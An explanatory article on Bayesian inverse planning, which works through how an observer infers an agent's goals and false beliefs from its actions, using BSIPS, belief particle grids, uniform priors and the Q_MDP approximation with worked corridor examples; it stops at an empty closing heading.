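# Inferring an agent's goals and false beliefs from its actions by Bayesian inverse planning

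## The problem of inferring goals and beliefs together

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for inferring what someone wants and believes from what they do. The observer assumes that people choose sensible ways to reach their goals, considers which combinations of goals and beliefs would make the observed actions sensible, and uses Bayes' rule to assign those combinations probabilities. Cognitive scientists developed the method in the 2000s to explain how people understand one another. *AutoToM* (2025), which tries to automate the modelling, still defines it as an account of how observers infer mental states they cannot see.

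An action alone doesn't reveal an agent's goal or belief, because it depends on both. *Belief, Desire, and Action*, a short philosophical essay, illustrates this with the choice to take an umbrella. Wanting to stay dry won't lead you to take one unless you also believe umbrellas keep people dry, and that belief won't lead you to take one if you want to get wet. An observer has to reason back from the action. If a neighbour walks out into the rain without an umbrella and you know she hates getting wet, you can infer that she hadn't noticed the weather. If you instead saw her check the forecast, you can infer that she doesn't mind the rain. If you don't know how she feels about rain or whether she knew about the weather, you can't choose between these explanations.

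*Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives a richer example. Harold leaves his dorm room on a Sunday morning, walks to the campus library and finds the door locked. The most obvious explanation is that he wants a book and wrongly believes that the library opens on Sundays. Another is that he is almost certain it is closed but needs the book so badly that a slim chance of getting in justifies the walk. The stronger his desire, the less confident he needs to be. If he arrives after hours holding a book due tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and be heading for the drop box. The paper calls the problem ill-posed, meaning that behaviour alone does not determine the answer. An observer also has to use context, which makes desperation a more plausible explanation at midnight on a Saturday than at noon on a Tuesday.

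### Agent, observer, belief

Harold is the *agent*, the one who acts, and a student watching him from a window is the *observer*, who infers his goals and beliefs from his actions. The *environment state* is a full description of the world at one time step, including whatever is hidden. In this example, Harold is on the steps, the door is locked, and the book is on the third floor. His *goal* is the condition he is trying to bring about, such as having the book in his hands.

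Here, Harold's *belief* is the set of probabilities he gives to the possible environment states, such as 0.9 to "open" and 0.1 to "locked". This is broader than the everyday meaning, since Harold also has a belief if he gives each state 0.5. A *false belief* gives high probability to something untrue in the actual state, as when Harold gives 0.9 to "open" and the door is locked.

Psychologists have been interested in false beliefs for decades because a false belief makes the agent's picture of the world differ from the observer's. Baker's 2012 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, which shares its title with the 2011 paper, describes the standard test. Sally leaves her marble in a box and goes outside, Anne moves it to a basket, and children are asked where Sally will look for it. When Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner ran the test in 1983, three-year-olds overwhelmingly said the basket.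 Children began to answer "the box" at around four or five. The younger children answered from their own knowledge, and any formal model that doesn't represent Sally's belief separately will make the same mistake.

The standard formal model that includes an agent's beliefs is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states of the environment, the actions open to the agent, how each action changes the state, the reward or penalty for each action, and what the agent observes. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action taken. "Partially observable" means that the agent never sees the whole state, so it has to act on a belief and revise that belief as it observes more. For example, a driver looking for a space in a multi-storey car park can see her own level but only has a hunch about the level above, and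 she weighs the tight space in front of her against the chance of a better one upstairs. If the agent can see the whole state, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP).

Bayes' rule supplies the remaining terms:

$$P(\text{goal, belief} \mid \text{actions}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, belief}) \times P(\text{goal, belief})$$

The last factor is the *prior*, how probable the observer thought the combination was before seeing anything. The factor before it is the *likelihood*, how probable the actions would be if that combination were the true one. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, how probable the observer thinks the combination is after seeing the actions. ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies prior by likelihood for every combination and rescales the results so that they sum to 1.

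An example with invented numbers shows how priors and likelihoods combine. Harold arrives at the library at midnight with a book under his arm, and the observer considers two explanations. Either he wants to borrow something and thinks the library is open, or he wants to return the book and knows the library is closed. Borrowing is more common, so the priors are 0.75 for the borrower and 0.25 for the returner. But a borrower would rarely come at that hour with a book already in hand, while a returner easily might, so the likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.8. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.075 and 0.2, which rescale to posterior probabilities of 0.27 for the borrower and 0.73 for the returner. The second explanation ends up more probable despite its lower prior because Harold's behaviour is eight times as likely under it.

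### Where the likelihoods come from

Rough priors can be enough for an observer, but likelihoods are harder to specify because they require a theory of how goals and beliefs lead to action. Inverse planning provides this theory by assuming that the agent is rational, meaning that it tends to choose actions that achieve its goal as efficiently as possible, given what it believes.

The assumption comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance*. In a passage quoted in the essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he describes treating something as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and desire given its place in the world and its purpose, and then predicting that it will do whatever makes sense in light of both. Dennett's method predicts behaviour from mental states, and *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes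 its own method as the same principle in reverse.

Dennett's intentional stance needs modifying when it is used to infer beliefs and goals from actions instead of predicting actions. His interpreter credits the agent with the beliefs it *ought* to have, which are mostly true, and this leaves little room for a false belief like Harold's on the library steps. Baker's thesis splits the stance into two principles. A principle of rational action ties behaviour to beliefs and desires, and a principle of rational belief ties beliefs to what the agent has seen. An agent can satisfy both and still be wrong if it started with a mistaken belief and has seen nothing to correct it. Sally is also rational to believe that her marble is where she left it, because she did not see it being moved.

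The models in this literature use a soft version of the principle, in which people are more likely to choose better actions but may still choose poor ones. Baker also points out that the principle concerns what observers *expect* of agents, whether or not agents behave that way. Those expectations are enough for a psychologist who wants to explain people's judgments, but anyone who wants the inferred goals to be correct also needs the agent to behave roughly as the model describes.

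### From goals alone to goals with beliefs

The name "inverse planning" dates from 2005, when Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe adapted it in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* from the saying that vision is inverse graphics. A graphics program computes an image from a scene, and the visual system has to infer the scene from the image. Similarly, a planner computes actions from a goal, and an observer has to infer the goal from the actions. The paper opens with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, turns around and starts to run. She may have been going the wrong way, left something behind, or seen someone she wanted to avoid.

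Two of those three explanations involve something she has just noticed or remembered, which the 2005 model could not represent. It inferred only goals, and it assumed that the agent and the observer both knew the layout of the world, so the agent could not have false beliefs. The 2009 paper kept this restriction but allowed more complicated goals, including goals that change partway and goals with a subgoal on the route. It also drew on experiments in which György Gergely, Gergely Csibra and colleagues showed infants simple shapes moving around obstacles. Given any two of the action, the goal and the environment, the infants could infer the third. This inference works because only one thing is unknown. Once the agent's belief can differ from the environment, the observer has to infer both the goal and the belief from the same action.

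The 2011 paper models the inference of goals and beliefs together, and its example shows why they should not be inferred separately. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit a campus with only two parking spots. A hungry student leaves his office and can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck, rounds the building, sees the Lebanese truck, turns back and eats Korean. The best explanation is that he wanted Mexican food most and thought the Mexican truck might be in the far spot, though it was not on campus. An observer who assumed that the student knew where every truck was could not explain the detour, because a student who knew that and ended up eating Korean would have gone straight to the Korean truck.

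Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, wrote out the inference for a single step of such a walk. In words, the posterior over everything hidden is proportional to

$$P(\text{action} \mid \text{new belief, desires}) \times P(\text{new belief} \mid \text{percept, old belief}) \times P(\text{percept} \mid \text{situation}) \times P(\text{old belief, desires, situation})$$

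Reading the factors from right to left, we start with the student's initial opinion about the far spot and his liking for each truck. The paper uses graded desires, with one number per truck, where later models use a single goal. What the student can see depends on where he stands and where the walls are, and he revises his opinion based on what he sees. His revised opinion and his desires together make some next steps more probable than others. The two middle factors matter a great deal for the ill-posed problem because they give the observer a second way to infer the student's belief. The observer can work backward from where the student walks, and also forward from what has been in his line of sight. Once the student has rounded the corner, the observer can rule out that he thinks the far spot is empty.

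People who watched animations of these scenes gave judgments close to the model's, and later researchers moved on to tasks that need longer plans. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced *Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (SIPS), an algorithm that revises its estimate of the goal after each action. One test domain was Doors, Keys & Gems, a grid puzzle in which a player picks up keys to unlock doors on the way to a gem. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) added opaque boxes that might hold keys. The player knew what was in every box and only the observer had to guess, so the player still could not hold a false belief. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) allowed the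 player to be ignorant or mistaken about the boxes. It extended SIPS to track the player's belief as well as the goal, and named the new algorithm *Belief-Space Sequential Inverse Plan Search* (BSIPS).

### A corridor with two boxes

Their puzzles have mazes, coloured keys and four gems. A corridor of seven cells is enough to reproduce the difficulty.

| | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
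| Above the corridor | | | | | locked gem | | |
| Corridor | free gem | | box L | | player | | box R |

The player starts at cell 0 and wants one of two gems. The free gem is at −4. The locked gem is one step above cell 0, and the player needs a key to get it. Exactly one of two closed boxes contains the key. Neither the player nor the observer can see which, though the player may have a belief about it. The player can move past the boxes. Each move or box opening carries a penalty of 1, and the player takes the key by opening the box that contains it.

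The player steps left, to −1. The player may want the free gem, or may want the locked gem and think the key is in box L. Both explanations make the step sensible, and the step doesn't favour either. If the observer already knew that the player wanted the locked gem, the step would be evidence that the player thinks the key is more likely to be in box L. If the observer instead knew that the player was sure the key was in R, the step would be evidence that the player wants the free gem, since a player with that belief who wanted the locked gem would have gone right.

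The two explanations also constrain the player's beliefs to different degrees. If the player wants the free gem, the key is irrelevant, and the player could believe anything about the boxes and still walk left. This explanation therefore covers many combinations of goal and belief, one for each belief the player might hold. The locked-gem explanation also allows more than one belief, because a player who thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the key has to start somewhere, and might start with L without believing the key is there.

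The player's further steps give the observer more evidence. At −2 the player either stops to open box L or carries on towards the free gem, and a player who opens the box, finds it empty and turns back towards R reveals a good deal about both goal and belief. The observer needs a procedure to keep track of all the combinations, and the one that Ying and colleagues use in BSIPS has four steps. The observer first lists every combination of goal, starting environment state and starting belief. For each combination, the observer then simulates how the world changes and how the player's belief changes with what the player sees. Next, the observer predicts how probable each possible next action would be for a player with that goal and belief. Finally, the observer reweights each combination by the probability it gave to the action the player took, and returns to the simulation step when the next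 action arrives.

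## Listing the hypotheses about goal, world and belief

BSIPS starts by listing every *hypothesis* it will ever evaluate. The list has one hypothesis for every combination of a possible goal, a starting state that fits the observer's first view of the scene, and a starting belief from a finite set. In the corridor, the player has two possible goals, the key has two possible places, and there are four possible beliefs about the boxes, which makes 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 hypotheses.

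The states on the list differ only in the contents of the closed boxes, which the observer can't see. Ying and colleagues describe each state as a set of facts, such as "key 1 is red" or "key 1 is inside box 2". The facts about the walls, doors and gems are the same in every state because the observer can see them. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, used similar puzzles to study which beliefs people mention when they describe a player. Their states are all the ways of placing up to two keys in the boxes that leave the goal reachable. For example, a single red key hidden in one of three boxes gives three states. If the boxes might instead hold a red key and a blue key, there are six more, because the red key can go in any of the three boxes and the blue key in either of the other two.

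A hypothesis only has to specify the goal, the starting state and the starting belief. The goal stays the same, each action in these puzzles has one possible result, and the player revises its belief by a fixed rule, dropping any state that conflicts with what it sees. The starting state and belief, together with the observed actions, therefore determine every later state and belief.

The state and the belief are separate entries in the hypothesis, even though both concern the contents of the boxes. The list therefore includes hypotheses with false beliefs, in which the belief disagrees with the state. The table shows the eight combinations of state and belief in the corridor. Each appears twice on the full list, once for each gem.

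| Probability the player gives to box L | Key is in L | Key is in R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | certain and correct | certain and mistaken |
| 2/3 | leans towards the truth | leans away from the truth |
| 1/3 | leans away from the truth | leans towards the truth |
| 0 | certain and mistaken | certain and correct |

### A finite grid of beliefs

The table has only four rows because BSIPS doesn't allow every possible belief. A player could give box L any probability between 0 and 1, so even two states allow infinitely many beliefs. BSIPS gets a finite set by dividing the player's confidence into equal portions, or *particles*, and placing each one on a state. The probability the player gives a state is the fraction of the particles on it. With three particles, the player's initial probability for a state can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

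The same restriction applies to any claim about the boxes, since the probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of the states that make it true. Other values can appear later, after the player looks in a box. For example, a player who assigns probability 1/3 to each of three boxes and finds the first one empty then assigns 1/2 to each of the other two.

If *k* is the number of particles and *n* the number of states, the number of beliefs is

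$$\binom{n+k-1}{k}$$

This is because each belief can be drawn as a row of *k* particles, with *n* − 1 dividers separating the particles on one state from those on the next. The row has *n* + *k* − 1 positions, and choosing which *k* of them hold particles fixes the belief. With three particles and three states, there are five positions and 10 ways to choose three of them. The particles are interchangeable, so swapping two of them doesn't make a new belief.

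The published account of BSIPS reports between 120 and 5,940 hypotheses per puzzle, and the formula gives both figures. Each puzzle has four gems as possible goals, so three states give 4 × 3 × 10 = 120 hypotheses and nine states give 4 × 9 × 165 = 5,940. The account also prints 5,490 for the longest list, apparently by mistake, since the number of hypotheses must be divisible by four when there are four goals. A laptop can go through even the longest list in full after every action.

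Three particles give a coarse grid. Harold, who was 90% sure that the library was open, would have to be represented as either certain or two-thirds sure. The corridor grid also has no place for a player who thinks the two boxes are equally likely, a natural belief about two closed boxes. The two nearest beliefs, 1/3 and 2/3, lean in opposite directions, and together they predict the player's first step about as well as the missing belief would. But if the observer knows that the player wants the locked gem and sees it step left, the observer will favour the 2/3 belief over the 1/3 belief. It will then attribute a leaning towards L to a player who thought the boxes equally likely and just had to try one first. Six particles would add the fifty-fifty belief and keep the thirds, but with nine states the number of beliefs would rise from 165 to 3,003.

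### What a uniform prior assumes

The observer also needs a prior over the list. Ying and colleagues make it uniform over the starting states and over all the ways of distributing three particles, so that it favors no state or belief. BSIPS sets each hypothesis's initial weight to the probability of the opening observation in that hypothesis's state. Here that probability is the same for every state that fits the opening scene, so all the hypotheses start with equal weight.

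Even a uniform prior makes assumptions about what players tend to believe. The table below sorts the beliefs on the three-particle grid. Its counts and the percentages that follow are calculated from the formula, not taken from published results.

| Number of states | Beliefs on the grid | Certain of one state | Split 2/3 and 1/3 | Split equally over three | Give the true state no probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
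| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 9 | 165 | 9 | 72 | 84 | 120 |

The last column counts the beliefs that rule out the true state, which are the ways to distribute the particles over the other states. With three states, 4 of the 10 beliefs rule it out. With nine states, 120 of the 165 do, so before the player moves, the observer assigns a 73% probability to the player having ruled out the actual contents of the boxes. In general, the share is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + *k* − 1), which rises with the number of states.

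The share of beliefs that rule out the true state is this high mostly because the grid is coarse. Three particles can cover at most three of the nine states, so every belief rules out at least six. A player with no idea what is in the boxes would give each state a probability of 1/9, but that belief isn't on the grid. Twelve particles would lower the share from 73% to 40%, but the list would grow to 125,970 beliefs. The 73% results from keeping the list short and isn't an estimate of how often people are wrong, though the observer's calculations still start from it.

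The prior also makes certainty less probable as the puzzle grows. With three states, 30% of the possible beliefs put all their confidence in one state. With nine, about 5% do, and half spread their confidence equally over three states. These proportions come from treating every possible belief as equally probable, not from a theory of confidence, and a different reading of "uniform" would change them. If each of the three particles were instead dropped on a random state, certainty would have a prior probability of 11% with three states rather than 30%, because only one sequence of drops puts every particle on a given state, while six spread them evenly. When Ying and colleagues score the probability of a sentence about the player's belief, they give it even prior odds to avoid such counting effects.

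The uniform prior also assumes that a player's initial beliefs don't depend on the true state. In the general model, the prior over beliefs can depend on the state, written $P(B_0 \mid S_0)$, so an observer could expect players to be better informed than chance. Under the uniform prior, a player on average gives the true state a probability of 1/*n*, the same as a blind guess, so the observer learns nothing from the player's early actions about where the key is. If the player in the corridor heads for box L, the observer may conclude that it expects a key there, but the observer's own probability that L holds the key stays at one half until someone opens a box.

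That seems wrong for many ordinary agents. If a colleague walks confidently to a filing cabinet, you would usually take it as some evidence that the file is there. An observer could account for this by making each belief's prior proportional to the probability that belief gives the true state. With the key in L, the four corridor beliefs, from certainty in L down to certainty in R, would have priors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and 0. A player who gave L a probability of 2/3 would then be right two times in three, and its walk to the left would count as evidence about the key. But because the last prior is zero, this observer could never conclude that a player was certain and mistaken, as Sally is. The uniform prior avoids that problem and suits puzzles designed to include players with false beliefs, but it loses the information in a knowledgeable player's actions.

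### The true-belief model

An observer can also assume that the player's belief always equals the actual state of the environment. This is the *true-belief model*, which Ying and colleagues used in their 2024 experiment with opaque boxes. Belief is then no longer a separate part of each hypothesis, so the list has one hypothesis for each pair of goal and starting state. Each pair's starting weight is the prior probability of the goal times that of the state. Four goals and three states give 12 hypotheses instead of 120, and four goals and nine states give 36 instead of 5,940.

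The observer doesn't know the state, so the observer still has to infer the player's belief, but inferring the belief now also means inferring the state. If the player in the corridor wants the locked gem and heads left, the observer learns both that the player thinks the key is in L and that the key is in L. This model puts all of $P(B_0 \mid S_0)$ on the one belief that is certain of the true state, whereas the uniform prior gives that belief a probability of 1/10 with three states and 1/165 with nine.

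A list that includes only true beliefs can fail to explain what the player does when the player makes a mistake. Suppose the player walks to box L, opens it, and finds it empty. The true-belief list for the corridor has four hypotheses, and the empty box eliminates the two in which the key was in L. In one of the remaining two, the player wants the free gem and stopped on the way to open a box it had no use for. In the other, the player wants the locked gem and knew the key was in R, but walked the wrong way to open a box it knew was empty. Neither explains why the player opened L. The longer list includes a player who wants the locked gem and wrongly thought the key was in L, which explains both the walk and the opened box.

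### What the list leaves out

The longer list has gaps too, and Bayes' rule can't fill them because it only moves probability among the hypotheses on the list. If the right explanation is missing, its share of the probability goes to the others. In the example of Harold at the library at midnight, the returner came out more probable than the borrower. An observer who had never thought of the drop box would list only the borrower, give that hypothesis a probability of 1, and be certain that Harold thought the library was open.

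The total of the raw weights may show that no hypothesis on the list fits the player. In that case, every hypothesis gives the observed actions a low probability, so the total falls faster than it would if one of them fit. Rescaling the weights removes this evidence. Even an observer who checks the total learns only that something is missing, not what it is, and a long sequence of sensible actions also lowers the total.

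The rules of the puzzles limit what the list of hypotheses leaves out. The player wants one of four gems, at most two keys are hidden, and the player knows that the puzzle can be solved. BSIPS cannot infer that a player is opening boxes out of curiosity or suspects a third hidden key, however strong the evidence, because those hypotheses are not on its list. It goes through the whole list, so it cannot miss a listed hypothesis by chance, as the original SIPS of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can because it relies on sampling.

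Outside a puzzle, no rules fix the list of hypotheses in advance. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) handles open-ended goals by generating possible goals from what the observer sees. In its Block Words example, the agent has stacked the letter "i" on the letter "n", and the model proposes that the agent is trying to spell "pink". *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (2025) constructs the possible goals and beliefs from a verbal description of the agent. Both approaches can reach hypotheses that no one wrote down beforehand, but the observer still cannot infer an explanation that the model fails to propose.

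## Predicting the next action from a goal and a belief

Once the hypotheses are listed, BSIPS predicts the player's next action under each one. It updates the player's belief with what the player has just seen, estimates the cost of each available action for a player with that belief, and converts the costs into probabilities. The observer then uses these probabilities to reweight the hypotheses.

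### Updating the player's belief

Suppose one of three boxes contains a red key. In one hypothesis, the player initially assigns a probability of 2/3 to box 1, 1/3 to box 2 and 0 to box 3. The player opens box 1 and finds it empty. BSIPS deletes the state with the key in box 1 and rescales the rest, so the player becomes certain that the key is in box 2. The player's belief about the boxes doesn't change between box openings, because the player can see the rest of the map from the start.

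Deleting states is a simple case of the *Bayes filter*, the standard rule for revising a belief in a POMDP. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, use the full rule in a module that keeps track of beliefs for a language model. If *b* is the belief before action *a*, and *o* is what the agent sees afterwards, the new belief is

$$b'(s') \;\propto\; P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

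The sum is a prediction step, which moves each state forward by the effect of the action. The factor in front is a correction step, which multiplies each state's probability by the probability of the observation in that state. In the box puzzles, the player never misperceives anything, so this factor is always 1 or 0, and a factor of 0 eliminates the state.

The prediction step is easy to leave out, and Chattopadhayay and Halder report that an earlier version of their algorithm did leave it out. Without this step, the algorithm gives wrong beliefs whenever an action changes the state. In the corridor, a player who had just taken the key out of box L would still believe it was inside.

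### A player with no states left

The deletion rule fails when a player is certain of something false and finds out. In the three-box example, suppose the key is really in box 3. The player, now certain that the key is in box 2, opens that box and finds nothing. The only state left in its belief conflicts with what it sees, so BSIPS has to delete that state too. This leaves no probability to rescale, so Bayes' rule can't produce a new belief.

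This can easily happen with a coarse grid of beliefs. Four of the ten starting beliefs in this puzzle rule out the true state. A player that starts with one of them and keeps opening boxes until it finds the key will have no possible states left. Ying and colleagues do not say what BSIPS does in that case.

The observer could give the hypothesis a weight of zero, but would then rule out that a player had been certain as soon as the player discovered its mistake. If Sally opened her box and found the marble gone, the observer would have to conclude that she'd had doubts all along. In the corridor, if the player found box L empty, the strongest earlier belief in L that the observer could still attribute to it would be 2/3.

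Another repair is to reset the player's belief to equal probability on every state that fits what it has seen. This is closer to how a surprised person behaves. Giving every state the same very small probability from the beginning has almost the same effect, because once the player has ruled out everything it believed, only those small probabilities are left to rescale. In the corridor, either repair makes a player who was certain of L turn round and head for R.

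### What each action would cost

Once the belief is up to date, the observer needs to know how attractive each action is to the player. If the player knew the whole state, this would be a route-finding problem. The *cost-to-go*, $Q(s, a)$, is the lowest total cost of reaching the goal from state $s$ if the player takes action $a$ first. A shortest-path search computes it.

A player at cell 0 of the corridor wants the locked gem. If the key is in box L and the player steps left, getting the gem takes 6 actions: two moves to the box, one to open it, two moves back and one up to the gem. If the player steps right first, that step and the step back bring the total to 8. The totals are reversed if the key is in R.

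The player doesn't know the state, so BSIPS averages the costs over the states it thinks possible:

$$Q(b, a) = \sum_i w_i \, Q(s_i, a)$$

Here $w_i$ is the probability that the player gives to state $s_i$. This is the *Q_MDP approximation*, named after the fully observable model, the MDP, that supplies the costs. Ying and colleagues cite a 2000 article by Milos Hauskrecht on approximate values for POMDPs as their source for it. For a player who is 90% sure of box L, the averages are:

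| First step | Key in L | Key in R | Average for a player 90% sure of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 6 | 8 | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 8 = 6.2 |
| Right | 8 | 6 | 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.8 |

The three-particle grid has no 90% belief, but the formula works for any set of probabilities.

The printed pseudocode for BSIPS appears to contain an error here. The line that should add each state's share to the running total adds it to a quantity that the pseudocode never defines, though the equation makes the intended calculation clear. Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, print a similar sum with the running total in the right place. Their system, CLIPS, infers a person's goal from actions and spoken instructions in order to help.

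The averages take little computation because many hypotheses share the same combinations of goal and state. The longest list in the experiments has 5,940 hypotheses but only 36 such combinations. BSIPS runs the shortest-path search once for each combination and available action, stores the answer, and reuses it for every belief that includes the state.

The environment state in the hypothesis doesn't affect the average. A player who is certain the key is in L finds a step left equally attractive whether or not the key is there. At the first step, the corridor's 16 hypotheses therefore give at most eight different predictions, one for each pair of goal and belief. The actual state matters only when the player opens a box, because it determines what the player sees and therefore believes next.

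### From costs to probabilities

If players always took the cheapest action, one odd step would eliminate every hypothesis that failed to predict it. BSIPS instead uses a *Boltzmann policy*, which makes cheaper actions exponentially more likely:

$$P(a \mid b, g) = \frac{e^{-\beta Q(b,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-\beta Q(b,a')}}$$

Here *g* is the player's goal, which determines the costs, and the sum runs over all available actions. The parameter β sets how strongly differences in cost affect the player's choice. At β = 0 the player ignores costs and chooses at random, and when β is very large the player almost always takes the lowest-cost action.

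For the player who is 90% sure of box L, the two costs differ by 1.6. At β = 1, the probability that the player steps left is $1/(1 + e^{-1.6})$, or about 0.83. The next table gives this probability for other beliefs and values of β.

| Player's probability for box L | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.997 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| 2/3 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
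| 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1/3 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

The last column uses β = $2^{3/2}$, or about 2.83, which Ying and colleagues found gave the best fit to human judgments. At this value, the observer infers a lot from a single step. If the observer knows that the player wants the locked gem, a step left is 6.6 times as probable for a player who gives box L a probability of 2/3 as for one who gives it 1/3. At β = 1, it is only about twice as probable. With the higher value, a player who is certain of box L would step right by accident only about once in 300 times.

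β has no meaning apart from the scale of the costs. If each move cost 2 instead of 1, halving β would give the same predictions. The formula also depends only on differences between costs. If the locked gem were 100 steps further away, both costs in the corridor would rise by 100 and the player would still step left with a probability of 0.83. That is a substantial assumption about people, who might well care less about two wasted steps on a long walk than on a short one.

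The observer can infer β rather than fix it in advance. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put a prior over β in CLIPS, so their observer can treat a wandering player as less careful instead of inferring a strange goal. Even then, mistakes come from noise in choosing between actions, so the formula does not represent players who plan badly in a systematic way.

### Why Q_MDP undervalues looking

The averaging step has a flaw that matters when a player acts to find something out. Each $Q(s_i, a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ and then following the best route for state $s_i$. The player could follow that route only if it knew which state it was in. Q_MDP therefore assumes the player is unsure about the boxes now but will know the state after its next action, whatever that action is.

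Comparing the two ways of calculating the cost makes the error visible. Each action costs 1, so the exact cost is

$$Q_{\text{exact}}(b, a) = 1 + \sum_{o} P(o \mid b, a)\, \min_{a'} Q_{\text{exact}}(b_{a,o}, a')$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the player's belief after taking action *a* and seeing *o*. Q_MDP is equivalent to

$$Q(b, a) = 1 + \sum_i w_i \min_{a'} Q(s'_i, a')$$

where $s'_i$ is the state that the action produces from $s_i$. In the exact version, the player chooses its next action once for all the states it can't tell apart. In Q_MDP it chooses separately for each one. Choosing separately can only help, so Q_MDP never overestimates the cost of an action, and it often underestimates it.

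In the next version, a sign at cell 0 shows which box has the key, and reading it costs 1. The player wants the locked gem and thinks the boxes are equally likely to hold the key. Reading the sign and then going straight to the correct box gives a total cost of 1 + 6 = 7. If the player steps left without reading the sign, there is a half chance that the key is in L and the total cost is 6. Otherwise the player opens an empty box and has to walk the length of the corridor to R, for a total of 11. The average is 8.5, which is higher than the Q_MDP estimate. Stepping right has the same average cost. The probabilities below are for β = 1.

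| First action | Q_MDP cost | Q_MDP probability | Exact cost | Exact probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the sign | 7 | 0.33 | 7 | 0.69 |
| Step left | 7 | 0.33 | 8.5 | 0.15 |
| Step right | 7 | 0.33 | 8.5 | 0.15 |

Q_MDP correctly estimates the cost of reading the sign, but it underestimates the cost of moving in either direction because it assumes the player will learn the key's location after one step without reading the sign. Under that assumption, the player has no reason to read it. Changing β doesn't help, since actions with equal costs have equal probabilities at any value of β.

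A blank sign shows the problem even more clearly. Q_MDP still gives reading it a cost of 7, because it assumes the player will know everything one action later. The actual cost is 9.5, because reading adds 1 and the player then has to search anyway.

The error can be much larger when the player has no sign to go back to. If the boxes were 20 cells away on either side and the player thought them equally likely to hold the key, the expected cost of getting the gem without a sign would be 62.5. Q_MDP would estimate it at 43.

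### The same flaw with closed boxes

The puzzles that Ying and colleagues used have no signs, so the player learns where the keys are by opening boxes. The flaw matters less here because the player usually opens a box hoping to take a key from it, and Q_MDP does count that benefit. Q_MDP can also explain why the student walked round the building to check the far parking spot. The walk takes him towards the truck he hopes to find, so it has some value even if the observer ignores what he will learn on the way.

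But opening a box also shows whether the key is inside, and Q_MDP leaves out the value of that information. Suppose a player starts at cell −2, beside box L, in a corridor with no sign, and gives L a 20% chance of holding the key. Most people would look in L first, since looking costs 1 and the alternative is a long walk that they might have to repeat. The exact expected cost is 8 for opening L and 9 for setting off for R. Q_MDP gives only 7.6 for setting off for R, because it is calculated as if the player would learn where the key is after one step and could turn back if it were in L.

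At β = 1, the exact calculation gives a probability of 0.67 to opening the box, and Q_MDP gives 0.36. Opening L is better than leaving it whenever the player thinks it has more than a 10% chance of holding the key, but Q_MDP puts this threshold at one third. An observer who uses Q_MDP and sees the player open the box is therefore likely to overestimate how strongly the player expected to find the key there.

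### What the observer learns from the sign

The observer wants to know what reading the sign reveals about the player. This depends on how probable the action is under each hypothesis, again at β = 1:

| Goal and belief | Q_MDP | Exact |
|---|---|---|
| Free gem, any belief | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Locked gem, certain of one box | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Locked gem, 2/3 for one box | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Locked gem, 1/2 for each box | 0.33 | 0.69 |

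The two methods make the same predictions for players who have no use for the sign, either because they want the free gem and don't care where the key is, or because they are certain of the key's location and expect to learn nothing. Their predictions differ for a player who wants the locked gem but isn't sure where the key is, the player most people would expect to stop and read the sign.

Even under Q_MDP, reading the sign is slightly better evidence that the player is unsure than that the player is certain. An unsure player has no other action that looks especially good, so the policy spreads its probability more evenly across actions, including reading the sign. The information on the sign has no effect on this, so a blank sign would give the observer exactly the same evidence.

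Suppose the observer starts with equal weights on all 16 hypotheses in the corridor. A quarter of them combine the locked gem with a belief that leans 2/3 towards one of the boxes. The player then reads the sign, which gives the key's location. An observer with exact costs raises the probability of that quarter from 25% to 45%. An observer using Q_MDP raises it to only 30%, so it barely changes its estimate of whether the player wanted to know where the key is.

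Ignoring the sign is also evidence about the player's belief. Suppose the observer knows that the player wants the locked gem and sees the player walk left without reading the sign. With exact costs, this action is 4.3 times as probable for a player who is certain of L as for one who thinks the boxes equally likely. Under Q_MDP it is only twice as probable, so the observer underestimates the player's confidence.

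CLIPS uses the same approximation, Q_MDP, to decide how an assistant should help when it is unsure of a person's goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that people who are unsure of someone's goal usually ask a question, and that an assistant would need to plan over its own beliefs to account for the value of asking. In CLIPS, then, the approximation can make the assistant unhelpful. In BSIPS it is part of the observer's model of the player, so the observer can misjudge a player who is acting sensibly.

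### Alternatives to Q_MDP

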